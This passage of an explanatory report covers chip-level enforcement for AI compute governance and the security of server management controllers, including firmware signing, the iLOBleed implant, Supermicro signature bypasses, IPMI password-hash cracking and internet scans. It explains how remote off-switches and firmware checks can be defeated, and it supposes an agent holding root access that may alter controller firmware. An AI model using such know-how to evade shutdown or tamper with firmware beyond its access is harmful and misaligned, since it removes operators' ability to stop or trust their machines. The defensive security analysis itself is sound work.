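Ansari notes that sealing everything behind one boundary makes FlexHEG easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much performance is lost by passing all the data through one processor. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider building the features into new chips, retrofitting existing ones, and relying on firmware or software alone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEG modules "conceptual" and recommends pursuing offline licensing in parallel, which seems sensible because offline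 licensing requires building much less.

### What exists and what is speculative

In April 2026 Ansari rated seven ways of enforcing rules on AI hardware by how ready they are to deploy. "Currently deployable" means that functional prototypes or production systems exist, and "near-term" means that the remaining work is engineering, not basic research. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without working prototypes, and "speculative" covers concepts that no one has a clear way to build.

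| Enforcement mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers refuse service to a customer | Currently deployable |
| Export controls on chips | Currently deployable |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | Currently deployable for equipment restrictions and monitoring; near-term for a full system |
| Legal licensing and registration of large training runs | Currently deployable for reporting; requires R&D if chips enforce it |
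| Limits on connecting chips into large clusters | Near-term for outside infrastructure; speculative inside chips |
| Off-switches embedded in chips | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling of chips | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |

Every measure rated as fully deployable acts on companies, sales or accounts. The mechanisms that would work against an owner who ignores the law have not yet been built to the necessary standard. Ansari cites an earlier assessment that rated on-chip mechanisms low on readiness because there were no functional prototypes. Petrie's 2025 paper likewise presents only a design, without a manufactured chip or test results.

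Intel On Demand already makes customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of their chips. A RAND scheme that Ansari describes works in a similar way, cutting an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its performance. Intel's product shows that a chip can check a licence and that customers will accept this. But commercial products rarely face attackers with a billion dollars to spend and unlimited physical access, so Intel's product is not evidence that the check would survive such an attack.

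### Replacing installed chips

CNAS estimates that licensed chips, like secure meters, would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. A programme that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Manufacturers would keep selling chips without the mechanism in the meantime, which is why O'Gara and colleagues consider retrofits especially valuable.

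Rapid growth in the supply of chips would shorten the wait in one respect, by reducing the older chips' share of total computing power. Petrie cites Emberson and Owen's finding that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips was doubling every ten months. If that rate continued and every new chip required a licence, the older chips would provide half of the total after ten months and an eighth after 30.

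Older chips that work without a licence would remain in use. A developer training the largest models would soon need licensed chips, but someone running an existing model might need only a few servers and could keep using the older chips until they wore out. Usage licences would therefore give an authorizer control over the largest new training runs long before they gave it control over copies of models already in circulation.

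### One key for a whole fleet

Whoever controls the only valid signing key can halt every chip that depends on it by not renewing permission, without breaking into a server or announcing a decision. A hostile government could use this power, and a criminal could cause the same shutdown by disabling the renewal service and then demand a ransom.

Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote disablement because a few chip-producing states, mainly the United States, would control it. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones. Better engineering cannot remove the objection, because an off-switch that the owner could override would not serve its purpose.

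Petrie and colleagues would let several governments share the authority to sign licences. The number of signatures required affects both how hard a licence is to forge and how easily the chips can be shut down. If five governments hold keys and all five must sign, a thief needs five keys to issue a licence, but any one government can stop the chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, a thief needs only one key, and the chips stop only if all five governments refuse. If three are required, a thief needs three keys and a shutdown needs three refusals. Requiring more signatures makes a shutdown easier with an expiring licence but harder with an off command, so a rule designed for one could have the opposite effect on the other.

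## Updating a machine from below, and proving that the update is genuine

If firmware enforces a usage licence, anyone who can replace the firmware can remove the licence. An off-switch in a management controller has the same weakness. Operators can't forbid all firmware changes, because manufacturers keep finding flaws that need fixing. Each component therefore has to accept the manufacturer's new firmware and reject everyone else's.

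### Firmware, operating system and weights

An update to a server that runs a model can mean new firmware, a reinstalled operating system or new model weights. Of these, the management controller itself carries out only the firmware update.

To update firmware, an administrator uploads a file called an image, which the controller writes to its own flash memory or another component's. In *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, Goodin (2025) notes that controllers can replace the host's startup firmware even when the server is off.

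To install an operating system, the controller only starts the host from an installation disc, and the installer then runs on the host's processor. Many data centres use HPE's controllers to automate this, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*.

A controller normally has no command for replacing model weights, so the company would copy the new files over its main network and have the serving software load them. If the host's operating system no longer worked, an administrator could use the controller to start a rescue system that could fetch the files. Sending them through the controller would be slow. At one gigabit per second, 140 gigabytes of weights would take almost 19 minutes per server, even with no other delays.

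Suppose the complaints agent had root on the company's third server. To clean up, the company can reinstall the operating system and restore the weights from a clean copy. But Moore points out that neither a reinstall nor a new disk affects the controller's flash, so any change the agent made to the controller's firmware will still be there.

### Why a checksum is not enough

Suppose a firmware image consists of the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5. The manufacturer adds their total, 14, to the end of the file as a checksum. If a transmission error turns the 4 into a 6, the total becomes 16, and the controller rejects the file.

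An attacker can easily get around this by changing the total as well. Changing the second number from 1 to 6 raises the total to 19, so the attacker replaces the 14 at the end with 19. The controller adds up the numbers, gets 19 and accepts the file. Real checksums use more complicated arithmetic, but anyone can still calculate one for an altered file.

A signature requires the manufacturer's secret private key. In a miniature version of RSA, a common signature method, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the total, 14, the manufacturer raises it to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 20. The controller checks the signature by raising 20 to the third power, which gives 8,000, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 14, so the signature matches.

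For the altered image, the attacker needs a signature that produces 19. With numbers this small, the attacker can soon find that signature, 13, by trying every possibility. Real RSA keys replace 33 with a number hundreds of digits long, which makes this kind of search hopeless.

Signing a simple total would still be unsafe, because a different file can have the same total. The numbers 3, 2, 3, 1 and 5, for example, also add up to 14. Manufacturers instead sign a cryptographic hash, because nobody has a practical way to find a second file with the same hash.

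An unsigned hash helps only if it comes from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, advises administrators to compare an image's hash with the one the manufacturer gives. This check would expose a doctored copy from a third-party website, but an intruder on the manufacturer's server might be able to replace both the image and the hash.

Encrypting firmware does not prove that it is genuine. Encryption hides what is in a file, but an attacker who has extracted the encryption key from one machine may be able to encrypt a forgery for all the others. The secure-boot requirements of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops open designs for data-centre hardware, allow manufacturers to encrypt firmware but still require a signature.

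### How a sound update works

The main guidelines for firmware updates come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Regenscheid (2018), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, sets out how to protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that occur and recover from them. The public draft, Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, explains the parts of an update in detail. Put together, they work like this:

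1. The manufacturer calculates a hash of the new image and signs it.
2. An administrator with permission to update the machine uploads the image.
3. The component's root of trust checks the signature against a stored public key.
4. It compares version numbers and rejects an image that is too old.
5. If the image passes, the component installs it. A known good copy stays in separate storage in case the new one fails.

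The draft distinguishes an authentic update from an authorized one. An update is authentic if it comes unaltered from the manufacturer, and authorized if the machine's owner has permitted it. A component needs to check both, since otherwise an intruder could install genuine firmware whenever they chose, or an administrator could install a forgery by mistake.

The signature check depends on the root of trust, which holds the checking code and the public key. Nothing beneath the root of trust can detect its errors, so manufacturers usually either make it impossible to change or verify every change before applying it, according to the draft. An attacker who could replace the public key with their own could make any image pass the check by signing it with the matching private key.

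The draft makes each component responsible for checking its own updates, with help from another component if it cannot do so alone. On an AI server, for example, the management controller can distribute firmware to the GPUs. If each GPU checks the signature itself, an intruder who takes over the controller still cannot install forged GPU firmware.

A signature alone doesn't stop rollback, in which an attacker installs an old but genuine version. Suppose version 7 has a serious flaw and version 8 fixes it. Both carry valid signatures from the manufacturer, so an attacker with permission to install updates could return the machine to version 7 and exploit the flaw. The version check prevents this, but operators sometimes have good reason to go back. The draft suggests a special procedure for those cases, such as requiring someone to be physically present. Access through a remote console doesn't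 count as presence, because an intruder could use it too.

The recovery copy protects against a failed update as well as an attack. It needs its own signature, because otherwise an attacker could damage the main image to make the machine load a malicious backup. *Signed Recovery* describes how EDK II, an open-source base for host firmware, checks this signature. The check is meant to prevent an attack from permanently disabling a machine.

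Open designs for the root of trust follow the same approach. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* builds on NIST's three aims of protection, detection and recovery. The Open Compute Project also requires manufacturers to be able to revoke or replace signing keys, which matters if somebody steals one.

It also requires that a device's owner be able to take complete control, for example by replacing the supplier's keys with the owner's. This protects a buyer whose supplier goes out of business or stops issuing updates. But it would undermine a usage licence enforced in firmware, because an operator that could sign its own firmware could leave out the licence check.

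### iLOBleed and the faked upgrade

In December 2021 the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz reported malicious software inside the management controllers of HPE servers. It named the implant iLOBleed, after iLO, HPE's name for the controllers. According to The Record, Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which attackers used the controller to survive a reinstallation of the operating system. The attackers set the implant to wipe the server's disks repeatedly, so a restored server would lose its data again.

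The implant also blocked firmware upgrades while making them appear to succeed. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* quotes Amnpardaz as saying the implant displayed "all the right messages and logs". It also took the version number from the new image and showed it in the controller's web interface.

The false version number could be detected from the login page, because HPE had changed the page's design between versions and the attackers had not copied the new one. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces a login page from version 2.30 that is labelled as version 2.55. An administrator who checked only the number would have missed the deception, and Amnpardaz warned that later attackers might correct the mistake.

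Amnpardaz did not identify the attackers or establish how they first got in. Most of what is publicly known about the incidents comes from this one company, but HPE's support staff did not dispute that the implant existed. They said that it exploited a flaw in iLO 4 that HPE had fixed in 2017, and that the newer iLO 5 was not affected. A customer posted the staff's reply in *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's customer forum.

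An Amnpardaz employee replied in the same thread that installing the fix was not enough. An implant already in the controller would fake the update. If the controller was clean, an attacker could downgrade it to a vulnerable version, infect it and make it display the newer version number again. iLO 5 could block downgrades, but HPE had left that setting off by default. The employee added that the attacks had hit fully patched servers of several generations, including the one with iLO 5, though Amnpardaz had found the implant itself only in iLO 4.

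This made the usual advice hard to follow safely. In its case file *DIVD-2021-00039* (Hulshof), the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure recommended installing HPE's latest firmware. That was sensible for a clean server, but on an infected one the upgrade would appear to succeed and change nothing. Amnpardaz said there was then no trusted way to verify a server's firmware directly, and released a scanner later in January 2022.

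Disconnecting the management cable would not have prevented an infection either, since an intruder with root on the host could install the implant from there. Eclypsium says the affected controllers lacked a hardware root of trust, which could have checked the firmware independently. HPE's newer controllers have one, but *HPE iLO 5 security* (Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny, 2021) lists a 2018 flaw that bypassed iLO 5's secure boot, the check of its firmware at startup, and another from that year that bypassed the signature check on updates.

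### Supermicro's three attempts at a fix

Supermicro's controllers did check signatures, but they decided which parts of an uploaded image to check by reading a table of parts inside the image itself. An attacker could alter the table so that malicious code escaped the check while the signature still matched. In the five-number example, this would be like letting the sender choose which numbers the controller adds up.

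NVIDIA's researchers found the first such flaw, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. The security firm Binarly then bypassed the fix. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) disclosed that bypass in September as CVE-2025-7937, along with a similar flaw in other Supermicro products, CVE-2025-6198. Supermicro fixed both, and Binarly bypassed those fixes too. On one board, the second fix had removed the checks added by the first. Supermicro released the third set of patches in January 2026.

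An attacker could use these flaws to place code in the controller's firmware, where it would survive restarts and could reach the host. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), the public record for CVE-2025-6198, includes a CISA assessment that rates the technical impact as "total". GCVE (2025) gives the same rating for CVE-2025-7937. Neither record listed any known exploitation.

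An attacker needed administrator access to the controller to exploit the flaws directly. Binarly's founder, Alex Matrosov, told Goodin that the main benefit to an attacker would be making that access permanent. An attacker without it would have to get someone else to install a malicious image, and Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* warns that an attacker could trick an administrator into doing so. Matrosov also described how an intruder on a download server could replace the genuine images with malicious ones. A signature check should stop both attacks, but the check on these boards would not have.

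A root of trust was not enough either. On one of the two boards that Binarly studied in most detail, Binarly's code ran whether or not the root-of-trust feature was on. Ivanov still recommends turning the feature on where the hardware supports it, which is reasonable as long as the operator doesn't take it as proof that the firmware is genuine.

Ivanov reviewed Supermicro's January 2026 patches for both boards and concluded that they closed the flaws and blocked downgrades to the vulnerable versions. But Supermicro had not changed its firmware signing keys, so old images still had valid signatures and only the other checks kept them out. On one board, Supermicro had also put the new check in the controller's ordinary operating system, although the earlier checks ran in a more protected area, so an intruder with root on the controller might be able to disable it. Binarly has a commercial interest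 in the subject because it sells tools for finding such flaws, but Supermicro confirmed the bypasses.

### Failures reported in 2026

A file of saved settings can change how a controller behaves, just as firmware can. Administrators can usually save a controller's settings to an archive and restore them later, for example after replacing a board. In August 2026 Moore reported a flaw in this function, CVE-2026-65221. The archive had no signature, and its only protection was a checksum that the controller calculated and then ignored, so even accidental damage went undetected.

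A malicious archive could make the controller run an attacker's code with full privileges at startup. The attack did not require changing the firmware, so even a perfect signature check on firmware images would not have stopped it. Resetting the controller did not remove the code. Moore demonstrated the flaw on about four generations of the product but rated it only medium risk. In its draft, NIST anticipated this kind of problem by asking manufacturers to protect important configuration data as well as firmware.

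The archive was also obscured by several layers of encoding and encryption. Moore found the same practice elsewhere and argues that it leads developers to trust the contents too much. The developers seem to have assumed that outsiders could not forge a file they could not easily read.

Other manufacturers' products failed in different ways. Moore found that one had only a checksum on its firmware image. Another used signatures but read the public key from a file that a user could replace. In a third, a malformed image could cause a memory error in the code checking it, so an attack could succeed before the check finished. This last flaw is difficult to avoid entirely, because a controller has to read at least part of a file before deciding whether to trust it.

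### Controlling the off-switch through its firmware

Anyone who can install firmware on a controller can change what its commands do. On the company's third server, altered firmware could acknowledge a power-off command but leave the host running, or cut the power whenever the attacker chose. It could also report normal temperatures, hide entries in the event log and show the latest version number. iLOBleed is not known to have faked a shutdown, but it did falsify the information the controller reported about its own firmware.

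The company therefore should not rely only on a controller's report that it has stopped a server. A power strip in the rack often has its own meter and switch. If the controller reports that the server is off but the strip shows it drawing several kilowatts, the report is false, and the company can cut the power at the strip. The company can also check the network switch for traffic from the server's operating system, which stops when the server is off. An attacker would also have to compromise these devices to hide a false report.

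Comparing the eight controllers with one another would be less useful, because they would match if the attacker had installed the same image on all of them.

Repairing the third server would also take more than an ordinary upgrade, because altered firmware can interfere with any update that passes through it, as iLOBleed did. The company would need either a separate root of trust that can restore the flash before the controller starts, or an engineer who can rewrite the flash directly or replace the board.

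### Fast patches and careful ones

Suppose a manufacturer releases an urgent patch for a flaw in the company's controllers. If the company installs the patch on all eight servers at once and it is faulty, the company may lose the remote off-switch on every server. Each controller also restarts after an update and cannot cut its host's power while restarting. If the company instead tries the patch on one server for a day, the other seven remain vulnerable for that day.

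The better choice depends on how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The Supermicro flaws required administrator access or a malicious image, so a company that restricted access to its management network and stopped installing other images could reasonably wait a day. If attackers were already using a flaw that required no login, a faulty patch would probably be the smaller risk. Even then, the company could update a few servers at a time so that some off-switches always worked.

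Updating quickly is less risky when a controller has a good recovery copy, because it can restore its old firmware automatically if it fails to start. According to NIST's draft, automatic recovery is faster than manual recovery after an attack on many machines at once. However, it can reinstall the version that the attackers exploited, which would let them in again, and it can overwrite evidence that investigators need. Manual recovery avoids these problems.

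Rollback protection, by contrast, discourages hasty updates. If a new version turns out to be faulty after a week, the operator may be unable to return to the old one. Where a rollback requires someone to be present, the company could deal with eight servers in an afternoon, but a data centre with 10,000 servers would need 833 hours at five minutes each. The manufacturer could instead re-sign the old code under a new version number, but this would bring back whatever flaw the update had fixed.

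Manufacturers face a similar choice when they write a patch. Supermicro's first fix stopped the attack NVIDIA had demonstrated but left the underlying mistake in place, and correcting that mistake took another year. Ivanov blames poor planning and testing. More testing would probably have shortened the process, but holding back the first fix until it was complete would have left the simplest attack open. Releasing a partial fix quickly was worthwhile, as long as customers knew they would need another. Distributing the later fixes was also a problem. Matrosov told Goodin in September 2025 that Binarly could not find the patched firmware on Supermicro's website.

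## What thirteen years of audits found

An attacker could exploit Supermicro's firmware flaws directly only with administrator access to the management controller. Since 2013, security researchers have found many controllers that outsiders could get into, but reports of their work often confuse exposure, vulnerability and exploitation. A controller is exposed if strangers can reach it over a network, vulnerable if it has a flaw that would let somebody act without permission, and exploited if somebody has used such a flaw.

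If the controller of the company's third server is accidentally reachable from the internet but has no known login flaws and a long random password, it is exposed, but an intruder would probably fail to get in. If it has a serious login flaw but only one locked-away laptop can reach it, it is vulnerable but barely exposed. An internet scan measures exposure well and some vulnerabilities fairly well. It reveals very little about exploitation, which is usually discovered through logs or an incident investigation.

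### Farmer's findings in 2013

The security researcher Dan Farmer published findings about how controllers handle an IPMI login, and later audits build on them. Moore explained the findings the same year in Rapid7's *A Penetration Tester's Guide to IPMI and BMCs*.

Many controllers came with an anonymous account enabled that had a blank username and password. In the guide's example, this account had administrator rights, so an intruder could use it to change a named account's password.

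Farmer also found that a mode called cipher suite 0 did not check passwords, so anyone who knew a valid username could log in with any password. He identified the problem in controllers from HP, Dell and Supermicro. According to Fortra's *The Backdoor on the Side of Your Server*, a researcher at the security company came across a mode without authentication while reading Intel's specification, so the three manufacturers had not simply made the same programming mistake.

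The US government responded on 26 July 2013 with a US-CERT alert, *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)*. It warned that many devices had cipher suite 0 on by default and told administrators to disable both that and anonymous logins, which they can usually do in the device's settings.

No such setting exists for Farmer's other finding. Before a user logs in, the controller sends out a code calculated from the account's password, which anyone can use to check guesses at the password. The code is a password verifier, though most reports call it a password hash.

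### Why the hash cannot be patched away

The hash is meant to let an administrator's program check that it has reached the real controller. The program sends a username, and the controller returns a hash computed from that account's password and values both sides already have. The program repeats the calculation with the password the administrator typed. If the results match, the controller must have the password too, and the program then proves that the administrator knows it.

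The weakness is that the controller sends the hash before the other side has proved anything, so a stranger can get it without completing the login. The stranger knows every input to the hash except the password, and can try guesses on a separate computer until one produces the same hash. The controller can't lock the account after too many wrong guesses because they never reach it.

A manufacturer that removed this reply would violate the standard, and its controllers might stop working with administrators' IPMI programs. Dell, in an advisory quoted by The Hacker News, calls the flaw "an inherent problem with the specification" and has no patch. The companies behind IPMI have stopped updating the specification, so a corrected version is unlikely.

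According to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, Supermicro built a fixed password into its firmware to stop the controllers from disclosing hashes, but this gave intruders another way past the login.

The same calculation requires a controller to store every password in a form it can read back. A well-run website stores only a one-way hash, so a thief who copies its database still has to guess the passwords. Moore found that Supermicro encrypts stored passwords with one key for a whole family of controllers, and that the key is in firmware anyone can download. Lenovo does better, giving each board its own key and keeping it in a protected chip.

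The risk from the disclosed hash depends on how hard the password is to guess. Lava, an Israeli security company, examined the passwords that manufacturers print on labels on new servers. Supermicro's have ten capital letters, which allows about 141 trillion combinations. Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). HPE's have eight characters, all capital letters or digits, which allows at most 2.8 trillion combinations. A laboratory server with eight GPUs took 32 seconds to crack each captured hash.

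At that speed, cracking a random 16-character password of upper- and lowercase letters and digits would take about 17 billion years. Operators cannot remove the flaw, but they can make it almost useless to an attacker by replacing every factory or memorable password with a long random one.

An unusual username gives only limited protection. NVIDIA points out that an attacker needs a valid username to obtain a useful hash, but its researchers could identify valid usernames from how long a controller took to respond. Moore still recommends a unique username and a unique password for every device.

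### The first counts

*Illuminating the Security Issues with Lights-Out Server Management* (Bonkoski and Halderman, 2013) presents a census of controllers on the internet that University of Michigan researchers carried out that year. According to Moore, they found about 100,000 exposed controllers, roughly 40% of them vulnerable.

Rapid7 counted three times as many servers. Dark Reading's *Researcher HD Moore so far has discovered around 300,000 servers online* gives its total as 308,000, of which 195,000 ran the older IPMI 1.5, which has no encryption. About 99,000 disclosed password hashes, and 53,000 allowed logins through cipher suite 0. The two totals differ too much for either to be treated as an exact count.

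Individual products had flaws of their own. In November 2013, Rapid7's *Supermicro IPMI Firmware Vulnerabilities* reported on a limited audit of Supermicro's firmware. Rapid7 also counted more than 35,000 Supermicro controllers on the internet.

### Later audits and the first attacks

Operators were slow to act on even the simplest findings. In 2018, the audit *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC* reported that the default passwords in Rapid7's 2013 guide still worked "with alarming success rates".

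Most researchers in these years studied particular manufacturers' products, and few returned to the IPMI login itself. Google's security researchers did in 2021 and found CVE-2021-39296, a flaw in OpenBMC that could let an attacker use specially constructed IPMI messages to bypass the login and gain full control. OpenBMC's developers fixed the flaw, which received the maximum severity score of 10.0. That score doesn't measure the likelihood of an attack, and Vulners' *OSV:CVE 2021 39296* lists an estimated probability of exploitation of only 0.3%.

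NVIDIA's audit, presented in 2023, confirmed that controllers still disclosed password hashes ten years after Farmer's work. The researchers developed nine working exploits for the 18 vulnerabilities they found, partly to check whether the company's own products were susceptible and whether patches worked. Exploits that work in a laboratory show that the vulnerabilities are real, but they aren't evidence that criminals have used them.

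There is separate but more limited evidence of actual attacks. Moore's history of attacks lists CVE-2017-12542 as the most exploited flaw in HPE's controllers, and the 2018 JungleSec ransomware as a case where attackers got into servers through controllers. The iLOBleed implant became public in 2021.

On 25 June 2025, CVE-2024-54085 became the first controller flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, almost twelve years after the first government alert about IPMI. Attackers had already targeted controllers by then, as in the JungleSec and iLOBleed cases. The catalogue records that a flaw has been exploited, but not how many servers were affected.

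CVE-2024-54085 is a flaw in MegaRAC, controller firmware that AMI supplies to many server manufacturers. It lets a remote attacker bypass the login and has a severity score of 10.0. The flaw is in the Redfish interface, so an operator that had replaced IPMI with this newer standard could still be vulnerable. BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software* advised operators to isolate their controllers at once and then plan a patch, because the update required downtime and testing.

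The flaw affected manufacturers of AI servers. According to *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, companies known to use the vulnerable product line included NVIDIA, Supermicro, Gigabyte, ASRock, Fujitsu and Huawei, and only some of the affected manufacturers had released patches. The list doesn't show that any particular AI server had the flaw, because it names companies rather than server models. An operator would have to ask the manufacturer about each server.

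### Lava's scan of May 2026

On 6 May 2026, Lava used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to look for IPMI services on the public internet. It found 36,872 addresses, more than 14,000 of them in the United States. About two-thirds of the total, 24,650 addresses, returned a password hash without requiring a login.

Lava then tested the hashes against lists of common passwords. The account with the blank username had a weak password on 6,240 controllers. In a separate count, 2,340 controllers had a named account, such as "root", with a password from a public list. Lava estimated that it could recover about a third of all the hashes by using such lists or the predictable formats of factory passwords.

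None of these figures is a count of break-ins. BTW Media distinguishes five stages from exposure to compromise: a controller may be reachable, return a hash, have a guessable password, accept a login with it, and come under an intruder's control. Lava's researchers measured the earlier stages and stopped before logging in. The scan counted addresses, not machines, and one address may serve several machines or be reassigned.

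Lava did find one sign of an intruder. Somebody had changed the login page of an exposed HPE controller to show a ransom note, which said the server's data had been encrypted and demanded 0.3 bitcoin. Nobody has confirmed the encryption.

The evidence on AI hardware comes from two servers at neighbouring addresses, run by an American company that rents out GPU servers and allows researchers to test its systems. Both used a current Supermicro board, and Lava recovered a password in the factory format for each. It reported the problem the same day, and the provider closed the exposure. The finding shows that a specialist AI provider can make this mistake, but two servers are too few to show how often it happens.

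Supermicro made more than half the controllers that responded. BTW Media cautions that this is a share of the exposed machines, not a defect rate, because nobody knows how many Supermicro servers aren't exposed. Supermicro accepted that attackers could plausibly recover its factory passwords and said it would consider longer ones for future hardware. It already advised changing the password during setup and keeping controllers on a restricted network.

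Advice of this kind is more than ten years old, but security teams still patch the operating system and forget the controller beneath it. In SC Media's *IPMI bug in BMCs found after 22 years, exposes 24,000-plus servers*, Justin Beals, head of the compliance company Strike Graph, says the bug went unnoticed for so long because controllers rarely appear in ordinary vulnerability scans or equipment lists.

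### runZero's scans and audit

Moore published a broader study at the Black Hat and DEF CON conferences in August 2026. It covered management controllers and other out-of-band devices, such as remotely controlled power strips, and combined a search for new flaws with scans of two populations.

For the internet scan, Moore's company, runZero, started with 170,869 addresses from 79 Shodan searches. Its scanner checked each address on up to 63 ports and compared the replies with rules that identify products. In the main count, 126,151 devices answered. The internal population was an anonymised sample of 130,448 devices from the networks of runZero's customers.

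The table gives the main results from Moore's Black Hat slides. "Open" means that an attacker could get in without a username or password.

| Measure | Internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in this count | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Open through flaws already known | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Open when the new findings are included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Disclosing a password hash | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

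The figure rose from 2.0% to 22.9% over the summer because somebody found flaws that were already in the controllers' firmware. An attacker who found them earlier could have used them.

Controllers on internal networks look less secure than those on the internet in large part because of how Moore calculated the rates. About 22% of the devices that answered on the internet were probably decoys, which researchers set up to attract and study attackers. The scanner identified them by signs such as an unusually large number of open ports and did not test them further, but Moore kept them in the total, which lowers every internet percentage. Without the 27,796 decoys, the share of open devices on the internet would be about 29%, the same as on internal networks. For the known flaws alone, the gap remains, at about 2.5% on the internet and 8.3% on internal networks. Moore attributes the lower internet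 rates partly to survivor bias, presumably because the easiest targets there do not last long.

The totals also vary between presentations. The Black Hat slides give both 126,151 and 125,430 internet devices. In the DEF CON slides, Moore says the share of open devices rose from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% on internal networks. That version counts devices with default or weak passwords as open, which could explain the higher starting shares. But this should also have raised the final internet share, which is lower than at Black Hat. The two versions also used different internet data. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports different totals again, with 86,000 exposed controllers and 120,000 internal devices. The safest conclusion is that roughly a fifth to a third of the devices were open, and that most of those open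 devices would have seemed safe a few months before.

Moore told the DEF CON audience that an attacker could now take over the majority of the world's IPMI devices without a password. This could be true of the devices Moore scanned, even with a rate below 30%, because many of them do not answer IPMI at all. According to one of Moore's slides, 50,945 internet devices do. If all 28,785 open devices were among those, 57% of the devices that answer IPMI would be open. Extending the claim to the whole world assumes that the scanned devices are typical.

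runZero sells software for finding devices like these on a company's network, and its public notice, runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research*, includes a search for customers to run in its product. This gives the company a reason to emphasise the problem. On the other hand, it has published its scanner, OOBscan, so others can repeat the measurements. Lava's independent scan also found nearly the same number of devices disclosing hashes, although both companies used Shodan and could have missed the same machines.

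### What the 123 findings were

Moore's project confirmed 123 findings in the products of 31 manufacturers. Nine were critical, 14 were high in severity, and the other 100 ranged from medium to informative. Moore drafted 35 advisories for eight of the manufacturers. The 123 findings include some in power equipment and console servers, as well as those in management controllers.

Most of the flaws require a valid login. An attacker who has an account with few privileges could use such a flaw to become an administrator, keep access after a restart, or reach the host. Four sequences of flaws, in firmware from three sources, give an attacker administrator access without a login.

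Several of the worst flaws are in the IPMI login. In some products, a controller that receives the login steps out of order can treat the session as if it had checked the password. In OpenBMC, one error makes the controller check a login against a default key in its own code instead of the user's password. Because that key is the same everywhere the code is used, it provides no protection.

Other flaws affect sessions after the login. An administrator's program and the controller can agree to encrypt their messages and reject altered ones, but three separately written versions of the firmware accepted commands without either protection. An intruder who could interfere with the session might insert a command, such as a power-off, with the administrator's rights.

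Strong passwords do not protect against all of these flaws. One Huawei product had a built-in key that gave full administrator access through SNMP, a separate management protocol. Changing the administrator's password left the key in place.

The evidence is stronger for some products than for others. Moore tested flaws on nine physical servers, spanning five models from two manufacturers, and ran several other manufacturers' firmware in emulators. Some routes from the controller into the host remain partial or unproven. The scans only read information from the devices they reached, so "open" is a judgement about what an attacker could do there and doesn't show whether anyone has done it.

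### Finding flaws with language models

Moore's team used language models throughout the project. Between 1 July and 2 August 2026, the models processed 38 billion tokens in 206 sessions. Only 161 million of those tokens were new output, and most of the rest came from reprocessing earlier material.

The team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 manufacturers, unpacked them, and translated the machine code back into a form closer to the original source code. The models searched this code for possible flaws. The team then tried to disprove each one, tested those it couldn't disprove in emulators or on real hardware, and measured how common the affected products were. Measurement used half of the tokens, and developing exploits used only 6%.

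In one comparison, eight models examined the same part of an HPE controller's firmware, in which Moore's team tracked twelve points. All eight reported the same six points, and two others were each reported by only one model. Agreement between models helped to filter out mistakes, but keeping only the points that most models reported would have excluded three of the twelve. The models also overstated some problems, and Moore advises people to rate the severity themselves.

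Checking the leads took a lot of work. The manufacturers' firmware produced 620, and many were default passwords, shared keys or flaws that others had already reported. Still, a small company covered dozens of manufacturers in about a month, and attackers could use the same method. Obscure firmware therefore gives less protection than it did when an attacker had to spend months studying a single product.

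The release of OOBscan raises a similar problem because the tool lets operators find open controllers for free but also automates some of the login bypasses. When the tool came out, Network World described the flaws as largely unpatched. Moore withheld some technical details from the published DEF CON slides while manufacturers worked on fixes. An outsider can't easily tell whether attackers already knew of the flaws, so the case for releasing the tool depends on whether operators use it before attackers do.

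### Patches and advisories since August

Researchers have continued to disclose flaws one product at a time. On 15 September 2026, Moore's company disclosed the critical login bypass and privilege flaws in OpenBMC's implementation of IPMI. This disclosure matters more than one about a single manufacturer's firmware because many companies use OpenBMC code, including NVIDIA in its BlueField network processors. A fix to the shared code reaches their machines only after each company has built it into its own firmware and each operator has installed it.

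Eight days later, todb (2026) published *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story*, which analyses a flaw in Lenovo's controllers that lets a user gain root access. The team had found the flaw during the same project, then learned that it already had a CVE number from 2024.

runZero says it will publish details of the remaining flaws as its agreements with manufacturers expire. Its notice lists affected products from Dell, HPE, Supermicro, AMI, H3C, Fujitsu and Raritan as well as OpenBMC. Until patches arrive, it recommends keeping controllers off the internet and admitting only trusted addresses. Moore's first recommendation is to switch off IPMI wherever possible and use only Redfish. AMI's flaw shows that Redfish is not safe in itself, but this is still good advice, because a manufacturer can patch a faulty Redfish program and cannot patch the IPMI standard.

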